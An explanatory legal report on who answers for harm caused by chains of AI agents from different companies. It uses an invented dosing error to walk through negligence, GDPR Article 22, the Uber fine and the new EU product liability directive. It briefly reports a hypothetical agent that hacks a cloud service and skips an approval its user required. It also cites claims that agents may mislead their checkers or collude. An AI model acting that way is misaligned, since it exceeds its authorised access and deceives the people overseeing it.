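# Redress for Harm Caused by Chains of AI Agents

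## How harm arises in a chain of agents and what a claimant must show

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes several steps towards a goal, using tools or other agents, without a person approving each step. Businesses already use agents for coding, customer service and office routines such as scheduling. Some agents also deal with agents from other companies. Two or more agents from different companies form an agent chain when they act on one another's messages or outputs.

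People harmed by a chain of AI agents can seek redress in the form of the reversal of a decision, compensation, or an order to stop. Their claims rest mostly on older rules about carelessness, defective products and personal data, and lawyers disagree about how well those rules fit agent chains. The hardest cases are those in which every agent worked as designed and somebody was still harmed.

### Who stands behind an agent

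In the spring of 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) discussed liability with more than 20 lawyers from government, universities, law firms and companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The resulting discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), describes an agent as a language model joined to tools. The model plans the work by splitting a goal into smaller tasks, choosing a way to do each one and trying another when that fails. The tools, which are usually conventional code, carry out the steps, for instance by updating a database or searching the web. An agent's mistake can become an order or a payment straight away, whereas a chatbot's mistake normally does damage only after a person acts on it.

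Several companies share in making this work, and each controls only a part of it. The table draws on IMDA's working list.

| Role | What it controls | What it does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer (trains the AI model) | Training data, safety tests, limits on unsafe output | How others adapt, instruct and use the model |
| Tool supplier | How the tool works, its security, who may call it | When an agent calls the tool, and for what purpose |
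| Provider (supplies the agent under its own name) | The agent's standing instructions, its choice of tools, points at which a human must approve | How far the deployer relies on the results, and the quality of the deployer's data |
| Deployer (puts the agent to use) | Permissions, the task, human oversight | Flaws in the agent's design, failures of outside tools |
| User | The goal, the instructions, approval when the agent asks for it | The agent's underlying behaviour |

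One company can fill several of these roles. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI mainly through duties on the companies that supply and use it, recognises fewer of them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act has categories for model providers, system providers and deployers, but none for a company that supplies only the tools. The Act leaves dealings with such a company largely to contract. It also gives an injured person no right to sue, so anyone who wants compensation must seek it under other law.

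### How agents from different companies come to work together

In a common arrangement, an orchestrating agent receives a request, splits it up and hands the pieces to specialist agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report that no agent in the group could produce alone. One agent finds market news and company filings, another extracts revenue and income from the filings, and a third runs code on the figures to look for trends. The orchestrator then writes the summary.

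Agents at different companies need a common way to find and address one another. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, for messages between agents, both provide one. They let an agent discover a skill elsewhere and route a task to it while a job is running.

That timing matters for liability. Srinivasan observes in a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that when a coordinating agent selects specialist agents from different companies, no human has chosen that combination. The deployer may not even know which agents worked on its behalf.

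*Operational Agency* (2026) concludes that when an agent absorbs a harmful strategy from thousands of others on a platform where agents mix freely, its conduct may not be traceable to any one person's choices. According to the same paper, a court can still examine whether the platform's operator was careful in choosing to let the agents interact without moderation.

### An invented example: Marta's prescription

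In an invented case, Marta's personal assistant, from provider A, starts renewing a prescription for her. It contacts her pharmacy's ordering agent, which comes from provider B. The pharmacy's agent then requests approval of the cover and the dose from an agent that Marta's health insurer uses, which comes from provider C.

A's agent writes "10 mg", meaning 10 mg per day. B's agent reads the figure as the amount per dose, with three doses a day. C's agent checks only the limit per dose and approves 10 mg because it is within that limit. Marta's daily amount therefore rises from 10 mg to 30 mg.

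Each agent met its own specification. A's did not require a time unit, B's defined the field as a single dose, and C's set only a per-dose limit.

Different outcomes raise different legal questions. Marta may take the tablets, end up in hospital and lose €60,000. Or she may stay healthy, but a similar misunderstanding between the agents may send €4,000 of her money to the wrong account. Or C's agent may automatically refuse her cover. In that case, she may care less about compensation than about having a human review the decision, a right she may have under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

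Marta uses A's agent, and the pharmacy and the insurer deploy the other two. She knows both deployers by name but has probably never heard of providers B and C.

### What a claim for compensation needs

Details vary by country and type of claim, but Marta will generally have to show a recognised kind of damage, a defendant who is legally responsible for it, fault or a defect, and causation.

Damage is easy to show if she is in hospital, but harder in the other endings. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs outside contract, typically requires material damage. According to Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), agents often cause other kinds of harm, such as a violated right or a pure economic loss. A pure economic loss is lost money that does not follow from injury or damaged property. A chain that moves only data and money will tend to cause this kind of loss, such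 as Marta's €4,000.

The claimant must also identify a defendant. *How to Count AIs* (2026), by Yonathan Arbel and colleagues, points out that nobody can assign responsibility before establishing which AI did what. This is difficult when identical copies of one model work alongside agents built on another company's model. In a chain, the responsible company may be one the claimant never dealt with.

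To show fault, Marta must prove that a company took less care than the law requires. To show a defect under product liability law, she must prove that the product lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If every agent met its specification, she cannot rely on a malfunction and must argue that a specification was itself inadequate.

A claimant may not succeed in negligence. IMDA's group applied negligence law to a hypothetical case in which a woman tells her AI agent to sign her up at midnight for a popular class. The cloud service holding her details is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it. She has told the agent to ask before any high-impact step. The agent acknowledges this in its recorded reasoning but goes ahead because she is asleep and the class will fill up. The group examined each company involved and accepted that all of them might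 have taken reasonable care and the incident could still have happened.

Marta's case looks stronger on causation, at least in principle. In English law, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a person is usually liable only for loss that would not have happened but for their act or omission, and only if no intervening act breaks the chain of causation. A time unit in A's message, a query from B's agent or a daily limit in C's agent would each have prevented the overdose, so the conduct of all three companies seems to meet the "but for" part of the test. The unusual way the overdose happened need not defeat her claim either because, as IMDA notes, common-law courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, regardless of how it came about. Injury from a wrong dose is an obvious risk of software that handles prescriptions. The example states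 what each agent wrote and checked, but Marta would have to get that information from the records of several companies, if they kept any.

### The problem of many hands

Business ethicists call this a "many hands" problem. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) says that one exists when something bad happens at a company and no individual is clearly responsible, because so many people had a part in it. Gardhouse and colleagues, who cite a 1996 article by Helen Nissenbaum on accountability in computing, stress that knowledge and control fragment along with responsibility, so nobody in the chain sees the whole risk.

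The idea differs from the "responsibility gap", a term that Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for machines whose behaviour their manufacturers cannot foresee. Marta would still get the overdose if all three agents were predictable and behaved the same way every time.

Discussions of the problem of many hands also tend to conflate two difficulties that IMDA's group distinguished. The first is a difficulty of principle, because it may be unclear who is to blame, or in what proportion, even when all the facts are known. The second is a difficulty of evidence, because cost, time and trade secrecy may prevent the facts from being known.

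*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a chain of responsibility among many agents may have no unique end unless people have specified the promises that define each agent's behaviour in enough detail. This seems right in Marta's case. Had A promised to state every dose with a time unit, the missing words "per day" would clearly be A's failure. But such a promise would most naturally be in a contract between the companies, and ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it. Contracts also tend to shift the legal burden down the chain. Interface attributes this to the weak bargaining position of deployers, which here would be the pharmacy and the insurer.

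Some experimental work suggests the same. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty researchers probe live agents for two weeks. They report that when one agent's action triggers another's, accountability becomes diffuse in a way that has no clear precedent in traditional software. They based this interpretation on case studies and did not try to measure how diffuse accountability became.

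### Faults inside one agent and harms between agents

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, sort the problems by where they start. They use principal-agent theory, which studies what goes wrong when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another that knows more about how the work is going. They draw mostly on American law.

Some faults are inherent in a single agent. Its behaviour can change when somebody rephrases an instruction or when irrelevant context distracts it. Its instructions are always incomplete, because anticipating every situation is impractical. It may also flatter or mislead the person who is supposed to check its work. US courts can hold whoever delegated the task liable for harm from such faults. Choosing an agent without due diligence can amount to negligent selection, and failing to monitor it can amount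 to negligent supervision. The monitoring required depends on the stakes, so an agent that draws up plans for a public library and orders the building materials needs more than one that books a holiday.

Other harms arise only from interactions between agents. One agent's messages can change how another behaves. Agents lower in a hierarchy are further from the human principal and harder to monitor, and a person may see only the exchanges with the head agent. Noise in one agent's output can disrupt the agents downstream, which Gabison and Xian call a failure cascade. Agents can also collude at the expense of outsiders.

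Where the agents come from different providers, a court could try to divide the harm according to each one's contribution. Gabison and Xian expect judges to avoid this because the estimate is so complex. They say a court could instead make each company liable for the whole loss (joint and several liability), or infer carelessness from the harm itself. It could even class the use of such systems as a risky activity and impose strict liability, a duty to pay without proof of carelessness. They warn against placing liability on the orchestrator alone, since that would give no incentive to improve the agents working under it.

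Marta's overdose can be described either as emergent harm or as the result of one or two inherent faults. A's agent sent a dose without a time unit, and incomplete specification is on the list of inherent faults. C's agent never checked the daily total. Marta's lawyer would want to argue inherent faults, because courts already recognise claims for those. The defendants' lawyers would insist that the harm arose from the interaction between the agents and cannot be attributed to any one of them. Much of the litigation over agent chains may be about which description applies.

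All of this is a forecast. Gabison and Xian wrote before agents were deployed in large numbers, relied on laboratory findings and hypotheticals, and had in mind systems of at most a few dozen agents.

### Whether existing doctrines fit

Srinivasan is more pessimistic and argues that doctrines made for a single agent fail when applied to a chain. The component parts doctrine in US product liability, which separates the responsibility of a part's maker from that of the company assembling the product, assumes that somebody chose the parts in advance. If an agent chooses them at run time, a court must decide whether the orchestrator's developer "assembled" a product whose components it never specified. *Respondeat superior*, the rule that an employer answers for an employee's wrongs, requires a principal who authorised the act, and that authority can no longer be traced to a principal when agents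 delegate across companies on their own. Rules on joint tortfeasors, meaning several wrongdoers who contribute to one harm, could apply in theory, but the claimant has to show what each developer contributed, which requires a record of what passed at every handoff.

These objections differ in strength. Marta's pharmacy and insurer deliberately deployed their agents for this kind of dealing, so the worry about authority is weaker for her than for someone whose assistant found an unknown agent through a protocol. Srinivasan also complains that California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, does not specify which of several companies loses the defence that the AI acted autonomously. But by her own description, the statute covers any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" the AI, which seems to include A, B and C. It does not specify how to divide the blame among them.

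Others think existing legal doctrines will be adequate. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that tort law has long had ways to spread liability across several parties, and that judges can examine how the human and the agent planned the task together instead of tracing every cause through the system. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, concluded that existing English law can largely deal with AI harm without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The taskforce's opinion does not bind judges, but Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that courts have widely cited its earlier statements on digital assets. Most of IMDA's group also believed that contract and negligence law could handle many cases.

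The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Srinivasan treats the lack of traceability as the central problem, and IMDA's majority, though confident, warned about the difficulty and cost of proof. Some members doubted that anyone could find out what had gone wrong inside such a system. Even a sound doctrine is useless to Marta if she cannot find out where 10 mg a day became 30. The pessimists offer little evidence of how often claimants will be in that position. Srinivasan asserts that exchanges between agents typically go unlogged but gives no figures.

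## Contesting an automated decision under GDPR Article 22

If the insurer's agent refuses to cover Marta's prescription, her main legal tool in the EU for changing that decision is Article 22 of the GDPR. It restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement.

The rule is much older than AI agents. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces it to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. An EU directive broadened the rule in 1995, and the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, kept it.

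### The three conditions

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their health, finances or behaviour.

Article 22(1) protects Marta even if she does not invoke it, although it is worded as a "right". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, settled this in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle.

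The refusal of Marta's cover is fairly clearly a decision. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and a refusal of insurance cover is much the same. The decision is solely automated if C's agent sends it without anyone at the insurer looking at it. It would still be solely automated if a person approved it without assessing it. As Rijo notes, the EU's data protection authorities wrote in their 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review".

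A decision has legal effects if it changes somebody's rights or contractual status. Marta's policy entitles her to cover, so a refusal probably qualifies, and going without medicine would be a significant effect in any case. The insurer might object that the tablets are cheap. But in a later CJEU case, the judges treated the refusal of a phone contract worth €10 a month as falling under Article 22, although nobody had asked them whether €10 was enough.

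### When a company may decide automatically

Article 22 allows three exceptions. A company may decide automatically if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

The insurer would probably start with the contract, and might argue that it cannot perform its policies without automation because it handles thousands of requests a day. Marta's lawyer would reply that staff could do the same work more slowly, so automation is convenient but hardly necessary.

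That argument may not matter, because Article 22(4) sets a tighter rule for sensitive data, which includes health data such as a prescription. The insurer therefore needs suitable safeguards and either Marta's explicit consent to the use of that data or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Marta's lawyer should check this first, because an insurer with neither the consent nor such a law has broken the prohibition even if the refusal was correct under the policy.

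AI agents complicate the consent exception. If Marta ticked the consent box herself when she bought the policy, lawyers can argue about whether her consent was specific enough. But her AI assistant may have ticked it while setting up the renewal. The GDPR defines consent as an indication of the person's own wishes, and it is not at all clear that software can give that indication for her.

When a company relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. A national law that authorises automated decisions must also contain safeguards, and the CJEU included the same rights among them. These rights do not guarantee a different outcome, because a human reviewer can read the file carefully and still refuse.

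If no exception applies, Marta has a stronger complaint, because the insurer should never have let the agent decide. She can take it to the data protection authority or to court.

### A credit score as a decision

Article 22 is simple enough to apply when one company's software makes the whole decision. The SCHUFA case matters for agent chains because two companies split the work.

SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the result to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her a rough account of its method and her score, which was 85.96% according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It refused to disclose the individual factors and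 their weights, citing trade secrecy, and added that its customers made the actual decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether the score could itself be the "decision" under Article 22.

The CJEU held that the score could be a "decision". The GDPR does not define the term, and the judges considered it broad enough to include the result of a calculation. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

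The judges were also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as an automated decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring under the rules on such decisions, because it would not have made one. The bank would have to explain its refusal but could not, since it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates a score. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The CJEU therefore ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

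The ruling did not make credit scoring illegal. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute on scoring could authorise it, and noted that the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts that it could.

### How far the ruling reaches up a chain

Genicot expects the ruling to affect every situation in which one body produces a score or profile and another uses it. Some agent chains fit that description. Suppose the pharmacy's agent, from provider B, rates every order for fraud risk, and the insurer's agent refuses any order above a certain rating. The rating evaluates Marta using her data, and the insurer's software almost always follows it. The pharmacy would owe Marta an explanation and, if it relied on a contract or consent, a human review of the rating, even though the insurer refused the order.

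Marta's actual problem is different. Suppose B's agent misreads her dose as three tablets a day and requests 90 tablets a month. Her policy covers 30, so in this version C's agent refuses. C's agent has relied on the figure of 90 as heavily as any bank relies on a credit score, but B's agent passed on that figure without evaluating Marta.

The SCHUFA ruling probably covers upstream agents that judge people but not those that only supply facts, however wrong the facts are. A lawyer could argue that this distinction doesn't matter, since Article 22 covers all automated processing and mentions profiling only as one kind. A court would probably hesitate to accept that argument, because almost any figure that one database sends to another could then become a "decision".

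It is also unclear how a court would apply "draws strongly" to agents that find each other while a job is running. The Wiesbaden court could point to a settled practice among banks, but two agents that have never dealt with each other have no such practice. A language model may also follow a rating in one case and ignore it in the next.

Genicot saw a version of this problem in credit scoring. The same score can be a decision when one bank relies on it alone and information when another bank weighs it with other factors. Yet the credit agency must tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how its customers will use the score. He suggests treating every credit score as a decision. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act comes close by requiring agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used. An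 equivalent rule for agents would have to define which outputs count as scores, which is harder when the output is a paragraph of text.

### What the company must explain

Marta can hardly contest a refusal she does not understand. The GDPR entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, a phrase the CJEU interpreted in 2025.

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court held in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not properly explained the credit check, and the ruling became final. The customer still did not get a usable explanation. The score she had received showed very good credit, although the operator had turned her down as a bad risk. In the enforcement proceedings, a court-appointed expert concluded that she needed the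 data used, the mathematical formula, the value given to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its ruling, a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, since hardly anyone could follow it, but it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. In the judgment itself, the court adds that a complicated system does not relieve the company of its duty to explain.

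This would help Marta. If the insurer told her that its agent would have approved 30 tablets but refused 90, she would see that something had gone wrong with the quantity. Insurers may find the words "actually applied" difficult, though, because a language model asked to explain a refusal can produce a fluent reason that may not match what led to it. An insurer that simply forwarded that reason could not be sure it had complied.

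A company can no longer flatly refuse to answer by citing trade secrets. If it wants to protect them, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. The CJEU also held that national law cannot exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, as an Austrian provision did. The process can be very slow. In this dispute over a contract worth €10 a month, more than five years passed between the Austrian court's 2019 decision and the CJEU's ruling.

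Article 86 of the AI Act also gives a person the right to have the deployer explain what role an AI system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must seriously affect the person, but it need not be solely automated, so the right still applies if an employee signs off on the agent's recommendation.

Article 86 is also narrower in that it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, and only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It gives no right to a review. For health insurance, the Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing. A private insurer's refusal of one prescription seems to be neither, although a public body's decision on healthcare benefits would fall under another entry on the list.

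Marta would have to wait in any case. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the postponement has been in force since July 2026. Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, so it probably has little effect before 2 December 2027.

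### Which company has to answer

The duties in Article 22 fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how personal data are used. A processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf, mainly has to follow the controller's instructions. In Marta's case the roles would probably be as follows, though contracts and technical details could change them.

| Company | Likely role | What Marta can ask for |
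|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Controller for the decision on cover | Explanation, human review, compensation |
| Provider C | Processor for the insurer | Compensation if it broke a processor's duties or ignored instructions |
| Pharmacy | Controller for the order | Access to her data, correction, compensation |
| Provider B | Processor for the pharmacy | Same as provider C |
| Provider A | Controller for at least some data, for instance if it keeps her messages to improve its product | Access, correction, compensation |

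Under Article 26, companies that jointly decide why and how to use data are joint controllers. Marta could exercise her rights against any of them, whatever they had agreed among themselves. An insurer and a pharmacy might well be joint controllers if they built a shared system for checking prescriptions, but probably not if their agents only exchange messages through a common protocol.

Even a joint controller may be responsible for only part of the processing. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the CJEU held that an online clothes shop with a Facebook "Like" button could be a joint controller with Facebook for collecting and transmitting visitors' data, but was not responsible for what Facebook later did with the data. By the same reasoning, a pharmacy could share responsibility for sending the wrong quantity to the insurer without being responsible for the refusal.

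Marta may do better by asking for a correction. Under Article 16, the pharmacy must correct inaccurate data about her. Article 19 then requires it to inform everyone who received the wrong data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also tell her who they were if she asks. The correction would then reach the others in the chain who received the error, which a review by the insurer does not achieve. The insurer would not have to reverse its refusal, but it would find it hard to defend refusing 90 tablets that nobody had prescribed.

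### Compensation under Article 82

If Marta has lost money or suffered distress in the meantime, she can claim compensation under Article 82. She must show a breach of the GDPR, damage and a causal link between them. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the CJEU held that a breach alone is not enough, but that the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. Article 82 also covers purely financial losses, so it could help in the ending where €4,000 of Marta's money goes to the wrong account.

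Marta could also rely on a breach of GDPR duties outside Article 22. Controllers must keep personal data accurate and be able to demonstrate that they comply. A pharmacy whose records show Marta taking 30 mg a day holds inaccurate data about her, and showing that B's agent met its specification is not a sufficient answer, which helps her in a case where no agent malfunctioned. However, the law requires only reasonable steps to keep data accurate, and the pharmacy's lawyers would say that it had no reason to doubt a figure that looked normal.

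A controller is not liable if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. A processor is liable only if it broke the GDPR's duties for processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. Providers B and C, whose agents did what the pharmacy and the insurer wanted, may therefore owe Marta nothing under Article 82.

If several companies are responsible for damage from the same processing, each is liable for the entire damage. Marta could collect full compensation from the insurer, which could then seek reimbursement from the others.

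In an agent chain, the parties are likely to dispute what counts as "the same processing". The defendants would argue that ordering tablets and checking cover are separate operations, which separate companies carry out for their own purposes. Marta would answer that her data passed from one agent to the next within seconds, and that all the agents were working on one prescription. Both readings are plausible. If the defendants are right, she has to show which company's processing caused which part of her loss.

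### Where the right breaks down

Everything so far assumes that an agent sent a refusal. Suppose instead that C's agent offers to cover a cheaper medicine with a higher co-payment. A's agent asks for a lower one, and after six messages they settle on terms that Marta would never have accepted. None of the messages is a refusal, and her own assistant agreed to the terms. She could argue that the insurer's last offer was a decision in the broad sense of the SCHUFA ruling. The insurer would say that the two sides had made a contract.

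A company can also try to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve each decision. Someone who approves 400 refusals a day is not meaningfully reviewing them, but Marta sees only a letter with a name at the bottom, and the evidence of how long the employee spent on her case is in the insurer's files. She could argue from the SCHUFA ruling that the agent's recommendation was itself the decision, since the employee nearly always followed it. But that ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so a court would have to extend it to a recommendation that never left the insurer.

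Article 22 gives people no right to contest an automated decision that harms them if the decision was not about them. If B's agent orders three times as many tablets as Marta needs, the pharmacy may run out before the next patient arrives. That patient could not contest the order under Article 22, even though it left him without medicine, because no agent used his data to make a decision about him.

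The most serious weakness is that the human reviewer may see only one company's part of the chain. The insurer's employee opens Marta's file and finds a request for 90 tablets under a policy that covers 30. The refusal is correct on those facts, so the employee confirms it. A's original message is in someone else's records, and Article 22 does not expressly require the reviewer to look for it. Marta can state her point of view, but this helps only if she already suspects a misreading.

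To find out, she may have to send separate requests to the insurer, the pharmacy and provider A. Each normally has a month to respond and can extend that by two more months if the request is complex. That is a long time to wait for tablets, so she would probably pay for them herself and dispute the cost later.

### The fine on Uber

A regulator can enforce the prohibition without waiting for affected people to sue. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions about its drivers and had not informed them sufficiently, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* dates the decision to 17 August and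 ranks the fine as the second-largest under the GDPR.

Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud. Low customer ratings could lead to temporary or permanent suspension. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French authority that received the original complaint, attributes the breach to the "complete absence of human intervention". The suspensions affected drivers significantly because they could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

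Uber called the fine disproportionate and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. If the courts agree, a human review after a driver has lost the account would not repair the breach, at least where no exception allowed the automated decision. Uber has appealed, and the EDPB stated in October 2026 that there was no final judicial decision. It also reported that Uber had stopped the violations.

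The case is partly encouraging for somebody in Marta's position. A French human rights association brought the complaint for more than 170 drivers, so none of them had to fight Uber alone. But the complaint was made in 2020 about events going back to 2018, and the fine does not compensate the drivers, who would need to bring their own claims under Article 82. The case was also much easier than one involving an agent chain would be, because one company ran the whole process and the authority found no human involved in it.

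### Proposals to change Article 22

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It would turn Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of cases in which companies may make them. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Marta would then lose her best reply to the insurer's argument about the contract.

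The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted part of this. The Council's first draft appeared to remove the change to Article 22's structure, which EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April from the Council's presidency, confirms that the next draft kept the prohibition with limited exemptions. But that draft also added a recital, an explanatory passage in the preamble, saying that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if full automation is not the only way to make the decision. This gave the Commission much of what it wanted on contracts, because courts use recitals to interpret the law even though recitals are not binding in themselves.

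The April draft would also require processors, not just controllers, to build data protection into a system's design, which could help people harmed by a chain. The Council of the EU presidency maintained that this would not alter the division of responsibility between them. Still, processors are liable under Article 82 for breaking duties that the GDPR imposes on them, so Marta could try to argue that provider B had designed its dose field badly.

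The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick stresses that this is not yet law and that every line can still change. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the institutions must then agree on a common text. The April draft is an uncertain guide to the result, because the presidency then wanted to drop a proposed article on using personal data for AI on the basis of a company's "legitimate interest", but the October position includes such an article. For now, the existing Article 22 applies.

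Outside the EU, California's rules on automated decisions will apply from January 2027. The UK has already moved away from the EU's approach. Rijo explains that since February 2026 British law has permitted significant automated decisions with safeguards, unless they involve sensitive data. Marta's refusal depends on health data, so the stricter rule would still protect her in the UK, but a driver who lost an account over low ratings would have to rely on the safeguards.

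## Claiming for a defective product under the new EU directive

If the overdose puts Marta in hospital, a human review of the insurer's decision will not get her €60,000. She could claim compensation under the GDPR, but only if a company broke data protection rules. Product liability law may suit her better, because it makes manufacturers pay when a defective product injures somebody, even if they took all reasonable care.

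The EU has had a law on liability for defective products since 1985, but lawyers disputed whether it covered software (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces that law and settles the dispute by naming software as a product. Wagner calls the new directive "nothing less than a complete overhaul" in *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (2024).

Each member state has to transpose the directive, which means passing a national law with the same content. Marta would sue under that national law, because a directive does not bind companies directly. Article 3 forbids member states to give consumers more or less protection than the directive does, except on a few points it leaves open.

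### Software as a product

Article 4 of the directive defines a product as any movable thing and includes software. Under recital 13, software counts whether it runs on Marta's phone or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system is treated as its manufacturer. The agents from A, B and C are therefore products, and their providers are manufacturers.

The directive also covers a free assistant if A supplies it in the course of business. Article 2 exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, such as a volunteer's program for reading prescriptions. If A builds that program into its agent, the volunteer stays exempt and A is liable for the program's defects.

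Providers may also rely on recital 13, under which information is not a product, so the directive does not apply to the content of an e-book, for example. A could argue that it sent only information, namely "10 mg". Marta would answer that she is suing over the software that wrote the message, and that software, according to the recital, can cause damage "through its execution". This answer is more convincing against B and C, whose agents ordered and approved tablets, than against A.

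### Who can claim, and for what

Article 5 gives the right to compensation to any natural person (a human being, not a company), including someone who never bought or used the product. If B's agent triples Marta's order and the pharmacy runs out, the next patient may fall ill without his medicine. He could then in principle sue B, even though Article 22 of the GDPR gave him no right to contest the order.

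Anyone who has taken over the victim's rights can claim as well. If Marta's health insurer pays the hospital, it may be able to recover the money from provider C, whose agent it chose to use.

Article 6 of the directive limits claims to three types of damage: death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, other than the defective product itself and things used exclusively for work; and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. Victims no longer bear the first €500 of property damage themselves, as they did under the old rules.

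Marta's injury is on this list. She can recover all the material losses that follow from it, such as medical bills and lost earnings. Whether she also gets money for pain and suffering depends on national law.

The €4,000 that went to the wrong account is not on the directive's list of compensable damage. Under Recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

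If the agents had overwritten the bank details in Marta's private address book and the payment had gone astray as a result, a lawyer might try to claim the €4,000 as a loss caused by corrupted data. Article 6 lists corruption of private data as a type of damage and covers all material losses that result from it, which, read literally, includes the €4,000. A court might well refuse to go that far, since the directive's example of such a loss is the cost of restoring the data. If the agents only misunderstood each other and corrupted no data, this argument isn't available.

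This exclusion matters for people who use agents to shop and pay. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers on 13 October that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details. A European customer in that position could not recover the money under the directive.

The refusal of cover is not compensable damage either. But if Marta cannot get the tablets elsewhere and falls ill, the illness is a personal injury, and she can claim for it if she proves that a defective agent caused it. Either way, she keeps her rights under the GDPR, because the directive does not affect data protection law (Article 2).

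Companies cannot claim for their own losses. The pharmacy gets nothing for tablets it has to throw away, nor does the insurer for tablets it approved by mistake. Both must rely on their contracts or prove fault. Self-employed people can claim for some losses. For example, a freelance translator can claim for a damaged laptop that she uses both for work and privately, but not for lost files that she uses for work, even if she also uses them privately.

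### Who is liable

Article 8 lists the companies that may have to pay.

| Who | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Develops the product or sells it under its own name | Providers A, B and C |
| Maker of a component | The component is defective and made the whole product defective | The developer of the model inside an agent |
| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU | A European company that brings a foreign agent onto the EU market |
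| Substantial modifier | Changes the product significantly outside the manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service | A software firm that rebuilds B's agent for hospitals |
| Distributor | Fails to name a liable company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request | A reseller of C's agent |
| Online platform | As for a distributor, if an average consumer would think the platform itself stood behind the product | An app store |

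The pharmacy and the insurer are missing from the table because using a product does not make a company liable for its defects. But Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* warns that a deployer can become a manufacturer without meaning to, by putting its own name on an AI product or substantially modifying it. A pharmacy chain that presents B's agent under its own brand may therefore have to pay for the agent's defects. Article 4 also counts companies that develop a product for their own use as manufacturers, which would include an insurer that built its agent in-house.

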